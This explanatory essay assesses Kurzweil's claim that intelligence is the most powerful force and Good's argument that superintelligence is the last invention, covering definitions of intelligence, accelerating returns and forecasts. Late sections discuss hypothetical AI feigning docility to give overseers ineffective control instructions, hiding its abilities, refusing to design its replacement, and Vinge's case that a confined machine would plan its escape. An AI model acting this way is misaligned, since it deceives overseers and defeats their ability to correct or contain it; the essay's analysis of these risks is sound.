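# The claim that intelligence is the most powerful force and superintelligence the final technological revolution

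## What the claim says and what its terms mean

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that intelligence is the most powerful force in the universe because "a more intelligent process will inherently outcompete one that is less intelligent." He made this argument while introducing robotics, which he ranked above genetics and nanotechnology (building products molecule by molecule) as the most profound of three overlapping technological revolutions. By robotics he chiefly meant strong AI, his term for machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence.

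The statistician I. J. Good, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have reached similar conclusions through other arguments. Their critics answer that power also depends on resources, institutions, culture, experiment and luck.

### Three claims

Kurzweil's sentence contains two claims. The competition claim is that a more intelligent process outcompetes a less intelligent one. The supremacy claim is that intelligence is therefore more powerful than any other force. People who accept both often add a finality claim, that superintelligence is the last invention or technological revolution humans will need to bring about, because superintelligent machines can do the inventing from then on.

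The competition claim does not by itself justify the "therefore" in the supremacy claim. A taller basketball team might beat a shorter one every time without height being the strongest thing in sport, let alone outside it. Similarly, ranking intelligent processes against each other does not show how any of them would fare against an ice age, an epidemic or a fuel shortage. The inference also requires that intelligence can redirect or get around everything else that moves the world. Kurzweil asserts something like this when he writes that intelligence "will inherently find a way to influence the world", if necessary by building itself a body. But that is a separate claim, and it could be false even if smarter processes always beat duller ones.

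Supremacy also doesn't imply finality. Even if intelligence is the strongest force there is, people might still have to go on inventing, either because nobody manages to build a superintelligence or because the one they build has other goals. In Kurzweil's own forecast, human scientists and engineers, their minds enlarged by machinery, go on extending intelligence after strong AI arrives. Finality could also be true without supremacy. A machine might take over all useful invention even if no mind could ever stop a star from exploding.

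The claim's strength also depends heavily on the word "inherently". Read strictly, the word allows no exceptions, so one clear case of a more intelligent process losing to a less intelligent one would refute the claim. A weaker version, that the more intelligent side usually wins when other things are equal, is much easier to defend, but it supports much less because other things are seldom equal.

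### Where the idea comes from

Kurzweil's book belongs to transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of body and mind. Writers on the subject now usually define superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain of interest. Kurzweil calls the period when human intelligence has multiplied billions of times over the singularity, and he placed it in the mid-2040s. He expected people to merge with their machines and regarded the result as still human, so in his account the winners of the competition are our own enhanced descendants. Many later writers describe the competition without the merger, which is a much less hopeful prospect.

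The thought that machines might overtake people is much older. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler observed that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, and suggested that people were building their own successors. Butler later worked the letter into the novel *Erewhon* (1872). The mathematician Alan Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951) as a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, much as in *Erewhon*. In the 1990s the Extropians, a transhumanist movement centred in California, debated such prospects on an email list to which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson contributed.

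Butler based the case mainly on how fast machines were improving, and Turing based it partly on the fact that machines do not die. Kurzweil's sentence relies on intelligence alone, so it matters what intelligence is.

### Intelligence as what tests measure

The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, such as comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits, and Binet compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. Psychologists later turned such results into a quotient by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. They have since given up the idea of mental age and now place each person on a bell curve with an average of 100.

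In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a qualified defense of intelligence tests. Scores are stable over a person's life and predict academic performance well. People who do well at one kind of mental task also tend to do well at others, a correlation that the psychologist Charles Spearman called the g-factor, for general intelligence.

IQ is the wrong measure for the competition claim, however, because a score only ranks someone among humans. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could get a respectable score with a set of specialised programs, such as one for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, and be almost useless at anything else. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, imagines the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane with the help of a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. He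 also notes that figures on the market value of IQ cover only the narrow range among humans, and asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. The size of the earnings gap between brighter people and others is therefore weak evidence either for or against claims about minds far above ours.

### Intelligence as hitting a small target

Human test scores can't measure every kind of mind, so Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an agent's preferences. He ranks all the outcomes that could have happened by how much the agent wants each, then finds the fraction that the agent wants at least as much as the one it got. The base-two logarithm of this fraction's reciprocal is the agent's optimization power in bits, so a smaller fraction means more optimization power.

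Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely by chance. An agent that gets its first choice has achieved a one-in-eight result, which is 3 bits of optimisation power. Its second choice counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, and its last choice counts as 0. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a one-in-a-million result is 19.9 bits, but questions whether the definition is fully rigorous, because it is unclear what should count as a million random tries. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can work out exact figures for most real problems.

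One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals, and asked what distinguishes them from intelligence. Another suggested that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, since the buyer of an iPhone hires the brains of the engineers who designed it. Yudkowsky answered that an intelligent agent has to hit small targets in many domains and do so efficiently, without using vast resources, so raw bits in a single domain don't count as intelligence.

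That moves the difficulty to the word "efficiently". Hanson objected that dividing bits by resources made little sense, and that an economist would instead write a production function, a formula for how output on a task depends on each of the inputs. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point about division. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, yet the second may be a far better design. He was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This is sensible, but awkward to use in the competition claim. The more intelligent side does better by definition when resources are equal, but the ordering can't settle which side will do better when they are unequal, as they are in most real contests.

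### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. An agent's universal intelligence is its performance in every such environment, added up with weights:

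Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action (or the odds of each action) from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which total reward never exceeds 1.
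- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula weights environments unequally because E is infinite, and a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects the simple pattern will do well in simple environments,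 which count more towards its score.

A toy version with three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3 bits, makes the consequences visible.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Middling | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Complex | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Agent A's total is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.0125, or about 0.69. Agent B's is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1125, or about 0.56. A is the more intelligent agent, but B outscores it by 0.9 to 0.1 in the complex environment, so B wins if the contest that decides who survives takes place there.

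Legg and Hutter think that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. They rank it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, even though Deep Blue would easily beat that program at chess.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If the three environments have equal weight, the averages become 0.63 for A and 0.70 for B, so B is now the more intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to set the weights. No program can compute K exactly, which makes it hard to build a working test from the definition, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). AIXI,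 Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score, could not run on any computer. The formula is more useful as a possible definition of "more intelligent" than as a way to find out which agent is more intelligent.

### Is the claim circular?

If "more intelligent" just means "whichever side wins", the competition claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing about the world from it. A defender of the claim might rely on this definition when replying that Deep Blue was the more intelligent party, at least at chess, because it won.

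A discussion under *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) shows how easily "intelligence" can come to mean the ability to win. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Alex Flint asked whether a pattern in one small region could steer a vast, randomly filled grid into a chosen picture, such as a smiley face, and conjectured that any pattern able to do so would have to be something like an AI. A commenter, itaibn0, replied that the successful pattern might be less intelligent than the structures it had to overcome, and make up for this with strategies its designer had worked out beforehand. Flint then asked on what basis anyone can call an entity more intelligent than one that reliably outcompetes it.

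itaibn0 gave a decent answer, which is to look at how each entity behaves in situations that are new to it, separately from the ingenuity that went into its design. A mousetrap outcompetes mice, but the cleverness in it belongs to its inventor. Another commenter pointed out to Flint that trees and bacteria also started small and reshaped the Earth, and Flint accepted them as the same kind of thing as humans and future AIs. That is consistent, but it stretches the word "intelligence" to cover anything that spreads. Legg and Hutter had already joked that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on the planet.

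If intelligence means whatever wins, the competition claim is true by definition and tells us nothing about the world. If it means a cognitive ability that we can recognise before the contest begins, the claim is empirical and may have exceptions. Kurzweil's usage is slightly inconsistent. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems with limited resources, including limited time, which is a cognitive ability. But he also counts physical skills as a fundamental part of it, arguing that more than half of the brain's neurons coordinate movement. Broadening the definition to include more of what helps a creature win makes the claim harder to refute but less informative.

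The version of the claim worth arguing about defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situation by learning, predicting and planning. This excludes muscle, money, allies and luck, so an intelligent agent can still lose. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks a player "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" forfeits it, so by the thirteenth round any sensible player is answering "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, answering "Yes" in that round gets them shot. Someone not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, whatever the outcome. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that such cases should average out over many contests, but whether they do depends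 on which contests actually occur, and a definition of intelligence can't settle that.

As of December 2026, AI systems can prove mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven, and no system yet exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain.

What people expect to happen if one does depends largely on their answers to four questions. Does competition select for intelligence, or for traits that take fewer resources, such as fast reproduction? How far can intelligence substitute for resources, so that a more intelligent agent can beat a better-resourced one? When does thinking stop helping, because the outcome depends on chance or an experiment takes time? How fast can an intelligent system make itself more intelligent?

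## Kurzweil's case from accelerating evolution

Kurzweil supports his claim that more intelligent processes outcompete less intelligent ones only through the broader argument of *The Singularity Is Near*. The book treats machine intelligence as the next stage of a process that began with the first atoms and has been speeding up ever since.

### How each stage speeds up the next

Kurzweil argues that evolution works by "indirection", meaning that each stage produces a new way of handling information, which the next stage uses to progress faster. Life took billions of years to arrive at DNA, a reliable record of which designs had worked. Most animal body plans later appeared within tens of millions of years, during the Cambrian explosion. Later evolution could build on those plans and develop brains further, and *Homo sapiens* emerged in only hundreds of thousands of years.

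A brain can try out a plan without waiting for natural selection to test it. Humans also had hands that could carry out elaborate plans, so they began to make tools. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of evolution by other means. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to develop and spread, the printing press took about a century, and the mobile phone took about a decade. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but later engineers set the main parameters and leave many of the intermediate steps to software. Once machines can do all of the design work, they can design their own successors at machine speed.

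Kurzweil divides this history into six epochs.

| Epoch | What appears | What holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Atomic structures |
| 2. Biology | Living things | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Animals that perceive and learn | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Tools and, eventually, computers | Hardware and software designs |
| 5. Merger | Human minds joined to machines | Brains and machines together |
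| 6. The universe wakes up | Intelligence spreading beyond Earth | Matter and energy in general |

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil says humanity is still in the fourth epoch. He expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine.

This history has two weaknesses as an argument for the competition claim. One is that Kurzweil says technology required not only a capable brain but also a change in the thumb's pivot point, which let our ancestors shape objects precisely. If intelligence means learning, predicting and planning, the thumb isn't part of it. A defender can reply that a mind able to design its own hands no longer has to inherit them, but that describes a later stage and doesn't explain how humans developed technology.

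A process can also speed up without its newest products displacing the older ones. Bacteria did not disappear when brains evolved. Kurzweil addresses this by saying that, as evolution moved towards humans, its objective became to outthink adversaries and manipulate the environment. That may be true of our own ancestors, but most species have not evolved in that direction.

### The law of accelerating returns

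Kurzweil calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. It holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up, and that their products, such as computing power, grow at least exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Kurzweil illustrates how easy this growth is to underestimate with the story of a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. The pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and the owner returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

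An appendix to the 2005 book derives the law from a small model, in which V is the computing speed that a given sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In the first equation, the power of computers is proportional to knowledge, W, and in the second, the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to that power. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

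Kurzweil then adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into computing as it becomes more cost-effective. If those resources also grow exponentially, at rate c₄, knowledge follows a double exponential, W = W₀exp(ke^(c₄t)), where k combines the other constants. This means the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His evidence was that computing power per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and about one year by the early 2000s.

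The mathematics is correct, but the exponential follows directly from the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. If discoveries instead get harder and knowledge grows with the square root of computing power, W rises only with the square of time, which is far slower. If knowledge grows with the square of computing power, W becomes infinite at a finite date, a result Kurzweil rejects because matter and energy appear to be finite. Determining which assumption is right requires evidence from outside the model.

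In the sequel, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did when the first book came out. That is about 13.5 doublings. If the comparison runs to 2023, as the book's chart does, each doubling took about sixteen months, which is also the figure he now gives. Doubling every year would have produced a gain of about 260,000 times. Computing power per dollar therefore kept growing exponentially, and very fast, but more slowly than the yearly doubling he reported in 2005, and these figures show no sign that the growth rate itself increased.

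### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known number comes from a different estimate, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He therefore expects the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

The figure depends on how one counts. By the end of the first decade the rate is 2, by the end of the second it is 4, and by the end of the tenth it is 1,024. Counting every decade at its closing rate gives

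10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. If it rises continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil seems to have used the closing rates. That method gives just under 20 years for the twentieth century, which matches his figure. Continuous growth gives about 14. His other claim, that this century will see a thousand times as much progress as the last, follows from either method, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024.

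The choice between closing rates and continuous growth matters more for particular dates. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) recalls a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who thought self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the current rate, and so concluded that it would take 25 calendar years. Closing rates give exactly 25 years (20 + 40 + 40 = 100), but continuous growth gives about 30.

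A bigger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress. Kurzweil's evidence includes how quickly people adopted telephones and mobile phones, but the speed at which a product spreads is a poor measure of how much difference it makes. He conceded in 2002 that the rate of progress is harder to measure than computing power and that people could dispute the details. Assuming continuous growth, the estimate also implies that the years from 2000 to 2026 should have brought about 73 years of progress at the 2000 rate, roughly five times as much as the entire twentieth century. That might be defensible for computing, but it is very hard to believe for transport, medicine or housing, given that the twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics and mains electricity for billions of people.

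### Why strong AI ranks above genetics and nanotechnology

The first of Kurzweil's three revolutions, genetics, would let people reprogram their biology, for instance by switching off genes that cause disease. But living things have to be built from proteins, which are weak and slow compared with what engineers might use. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an essay for the magazine *The Futurist*, Kurzweil writes that however well we adjust our DNA, we will remain "second-class robots", a phrase he borrows from the roboticist Hans Moravec.

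Nanotechnology would remove that limit by letting people rebuild bodies, brains and most other things molecule by molecule. Kurzweil still ranks it below strong AI because nanotechnology is powerful but not necessarily intelligent. He argues that people can at least try to manage a powerful tool, but that a superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled and would find its own means of acting on the world.

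In Kurzweil's account, strong AI and nanotechnology could each help produce the other. A superhuman AI could solve the remaining design problems in nanotechnology, and nanotechnology could supply the hardware for strong AI and the tiny robots to scan a brain in detail. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to come first, by a few years. His ranking of strong AI above nanotechnology therefore has to rest on the idea that intelligence directs whatever tools are available, not on which technology makes the other possible.

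Kurzweil also gives reasons why a machine that reached human level would go well past it:

- Machines can copy what they have learned. A person who learns French can't load it into a friend's head, but after one of Kurzweil's companies had spent years training a computer to recognise speech, other computers could simply load the result.
- They can pool their resources. A million machines can work as one and then separate again.
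- They can store billions of facts exactly and recall them at once.
- They can combine peak skills. One person may master musical composition and another transistor design, but nobody has time to reach the top of every field.
- They are fast. Electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times as fast as signals in the brain.
- They can inspect and change their own designs.

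This is a strong list, and copying is probably the strongest advantage on it, because once we have trained one system we can make any number of equally skilled copies. Some of the other advantages look smaller when we compare machines with organisations instead of individuals. A company can already employ both the composer and the transistor designer, and a library already stores information exactly. Exact recall has also turned out to be a feature of databases more than of AI. Language models, the systems that have come closest to the breadth of human abilities, can recall facts incorrectly, much as people do, although they can look them up.

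### A hundred people from a shopping mall

Kurzweil accepts that these advantages would lead a human-level machine to keep improving itself, but he doesn't think this would start at once. If a hundred people from a shopping mall were asked to improve human intelligence, they would not get very far, even with the design of the brain in front of them. They would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Making them think faster and remember more would not immediately solve the problem. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training would do much better.

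Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a machine able to pass the Turing test would be closer to matching ordinary people than experts. He therefore expected a period of consolidation after 2029, while machines acquired expert skills and knowledge, and expected the great expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s.

The shoppers and the engineers in the example have the same kind of brain and differ mainly in the training they got from other people. So even in Kurzweil's account, general intelligence needs specialised knowledge before it can do anything dramatic.

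Kurzweil's later view is hard to reconcile with this example. In the sequel, he expects that a machine able to pass the test will already be far better than the best humans in most fields, so it would have to hide its abilities to pass as human. AI has developed more in this way, reaching expert level in mathematics and programming while still making mistakes that an ordinary person wouldn't. If so, the first machines to pass the test will resemble the engineers more than the shoppers, and there is less reason to expect a wait of about fifteen years. Kurzweil still keeps the date of 2045, possibly because his Singularity also requires people to connect their brains to machines, which is a separate engineering problem.

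### Intelligence against "dumb" forces

If intelligence is the most powerful force, it must also be more powerful than the forces of nature. Kurzweil argued in 2002 that intelligence will eventually overrule the "dumb" forces that now govern the universe, and he complained that cosmologists usually treat it as irrelevant to the universe's fate. Intelligence would do this without breaking physical laws, by manipulating matter so skilfully that those laws produce the intended outcome.

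Asteroids are his example. Large ones have hit the Earth every few tens of millions of years and have altered the course of evolution. Kurzweil admitted that we weren't ready for one in 2002, but thought that by the time the next arrived, we would see it coming and send up a probe to destroy it. This has become more credible since 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

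Asteroid deflection is a fair answer to anyone who doubts that intelligence can overcome an unguided physical process. A small push, made early enough, can divert an asteroid that no one could stop once it arrived. But the push also requires telescopes, rockets, funding and several years' warning, and one success against a small asteroid is far from control of the cosmos.

Kurzweil expects intelligence to fill the solar system in the twenty-second century, using nearly all the available matter and energy for computation, and then to spread outwards. Computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold per decade, so thirty decades would multiply it by 10⁹⁰. He thinks that is enough to fill the universe within 300 years, provided there is some way around the speed of light. He labels this last part a conjecture. If the speed of light is a real limit, then there is at least one feature of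 the universe that no amount of intelligence can change.

He also takes the lack of any sign of alien civilisations as support. He argues that a civilisation at our level would need only a few more centuries to transform its region of space, so if there were many older civilisations, we should see their work. Since we see none, he infers that we are probably first. But the lack of signs would be explained just as well if intelligent species do arise but never become that powerful.

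### Did Kurzweil pick the milestones to fit?

Kurzweil argues that evolution as a whole is accelerating, using charts of major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, he plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. Critics object that anyone can get such a line by choosing the right events.

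Kurzweil replies with fifteen lists from different people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists differ in details but show the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis merged thirteen lists, containing 203 events in total, into 28 milestones and found the same trend.

This addresses the suspicion that Kurzweil chose events to suit himself, but not a bias that all the list-makers might share. People know far more about the recent past, so their lists become denser towards the present. Suppose a historian names one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on. Each gap is nine tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the chart shows a straight line whether or not anything sped up. The lists are also less independent than they look, since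 two of the fifteen carry Modis's name and he supplied the exact dates for several others.

Technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the charts are poor evidence for a smooth law that we can extend into the future. The record of computing prices is much better evidence because it measures the same thing each time.

### What happens when a curve flattens

Exponential growth in nature usually stops. Rabbits released in Australia multiplied until they approached the limits of what the land could support. A graph of such growth is S-shaped, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Kurzweil therefore has to explain why technology would be different.

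Kurzweil agrees that every particular method follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new method takes over when the old one flattens. By 2005, computing had gone through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then portable radios already used transistors. As a method nears its limit, the pressure to find a replacement increases, so more research money goes to the alternatives.

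He also doesn't think the final limits are close. He estimates that an ideal one-kilogram computer could perform 10⁴² calculations per second, 10¹⁶ times as many as all human brains combined.

The reply works well for computing, where the physical room for improvement is enormous, but it is weaker as a general law. Five successions in one industry do not guarantee a sixth, and other technologies have stopped improving without a successor. Airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s, although plenty of people would pay for a quicker flight. Kurzweil can answer that the law specifically covers information technology. But he also expects information technology eventually to include all economic activity, and the law would then have to cover aeroplanes too.

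Kurzweil's candidate for the sixth method was three-dimensional molecular computing, which in 2002 he expected to take over within ten or fifteen years. It hasn't taken over: chipmakers do stack silicon in layers, but the chips used for today's AI are still integrated circuits. The price of computing fell anyway, without the technology he expected to sustain the trend.

### The forecasts so far

Because Kurzweil attached dates to his argument, we can check some of it.

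| Forecast from 2005–06 | In the 2024 sequel | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Society feels the full effects of the genetics revolution by 2020 | Biotechnology extends healthy life during the coming decade | Reading a genome is cheap, but no treatment has greatly lengthened human life |
| Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Nanotechnology matures in the 2030s | Nobody has built a machine that assembles general products molecule by molecule |
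| Strong AI around 2029 | 2029 | AI outperforms experts at some very hard tasks, but not in every domain |
| The Singularity in the mid-2040s | 2045 | Too early to judge |

Kurzweil's most impressive forecast is the one for AI. In 1999 he first predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, when many observers thought it would never happen. As late as 2018, a survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and at one point it was as early as 2026, which Kurzweil notes put him among those predicting later dates. His date may still prove too early or too late, but it no longer seems eccentric.

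He was less successful in predicting the route. In 2005 he expected the software of intelligence to come largely from reverse engineering the brain, using ever more detailed scans. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, which he had also included among his methods, but they learned mainly from huge quantities of text and other data rather than by copying a detailed map of a brain. This counts in favour of his emphasis on cheap computing and against his emphasis on reverse engineering the brain.

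Kurzweil's physical forecasts have been less accurate. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice. The weight-loss drugs that millions of people now take work mainly by reducing appetite. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, but the cures he expected to follow have not arrived.

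A handful of forecasts can't settle much, but Kurzweil did best where progress depended mostly on computing, and worst where someone also had to make new materials or test a treatment on patients. Strong AI may belong largely to the first group. If so, the failure of the nanotechnology forecast is weak evidence about whether machines will outthink us by 2029. It is stronger evidence about how quickly they could rebuild the physical world afterwards, and Kurzweil's case for calling intelligence the most powerful force depends on machines doing both.

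## The argument that superintelligence is the last invention

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on trends continuing. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, needed only a definition and an observation about what engineers do. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine they could set it to designing a better one, and that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form, which comes down to five steps:

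1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
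5. So once people have built one such machine, they need invent nothing else. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 has a gap, because it isn't obvious that a machine that designs better than people can improve on itself. The natural reply is that people designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to beat their design. But Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, and a machine that is better than the best engineer isn't necessarily better than the thousands of people who might have worked on the first one. Copying probably solves this, since the owners could run a thousand copies that work together.

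The conclusion hardly depends on the explosion in step 4. Even if no machine ever improved on the first one, that machine would still be better than people at inventing, so they could leave the inventing to it if there were enough copies at a reasonable price. Someone who doubts the feedback loop can therefore still accept the finality claim. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that invention is mostly thinking. If the machine relied on people to build and test its prototypes, they would still have physical work to do, even if it supplied all the ideas.

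Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described how the first such machine might come about. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that it would happen before the end of the century. Both dates were wrong, but the argument is about what would follow from such a machine, whenever it arrives.

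### "Need ever make" and "docile enough"

The words "need ever make" are about what people would have to do. They don't imply that invention would stop, or even that people would stop inventing.

The condition about docility is just as important, but people often leave it out. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on the quotation site organism.earth, ends the sentence at "ever make". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains about this omission and infers from the condition that Good didn't expect people to know how to control the machine unless it told them.

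This condition is rather demanding because the instructions for controlling the machine come from the machine itself, so it has to be docile before anyone knows how to control it. If it only pretended to be docile, it could supply instructions that didn't work, and its less intelligent owners might not notice. Good had already written in 1959 that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

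Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping a machine takeover. He didn't withdraw any of the five steps in the note, and he seems to have still believed in an intelligence explosion but lost confidence that the machine would be docile.

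### Vinge's and Bostrom's versions

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge didn't think confinement would work either. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to plan an escape for about every 32 seconds of the masters' time. The prisoner's advantage is a little smaller than it sounds, because a master who takes a minute to answer a question keeps the prisoner waiting for almost two years. Vinge also rejected building strict rules into the machine. He expected such rules to make it less capable than unrestricted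 machines, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs.

He distinguished this "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks better as well as faster. A dog's mind sped up to live through a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight. But the weak kind might be enough for Good's conclusion, since a competent human inventor running a million times faster would do 114 years of thinking in an hour.

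Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, even if nobody improved the software. If processor speed doubled every eighteen months, the same AI would think eight times as fast after four and a half years. He also expected people to keep developing AI without a guarantee of safety, because every step towards superintelligence brings benefits and none is a natural place to stop. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent, so one can accept his argument about what follows human-level AI without expecting superintelligence soon.

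### Why superintelligence might decide everything else

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, softened Good's conclusion slightly, writing that superintelligence "may be" the last invention humans ever need to make. But he also gave reasons to regard it as more than just another important technology.

The most direct reason is that a better inventor speeds up every field. A new vaccine doesn't help engineers design spacecraft, but a superintelligence could work on both vaccines and spacecraft. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop almost any technology we can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing, an end to ageing and weapons capable of safely disarming a nuclear power. For the same reason, he found it hard to think of a problem that it could not solve or at least help with. An editor of the book containing Good's 1962 essay had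 been less sure, and added a note that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

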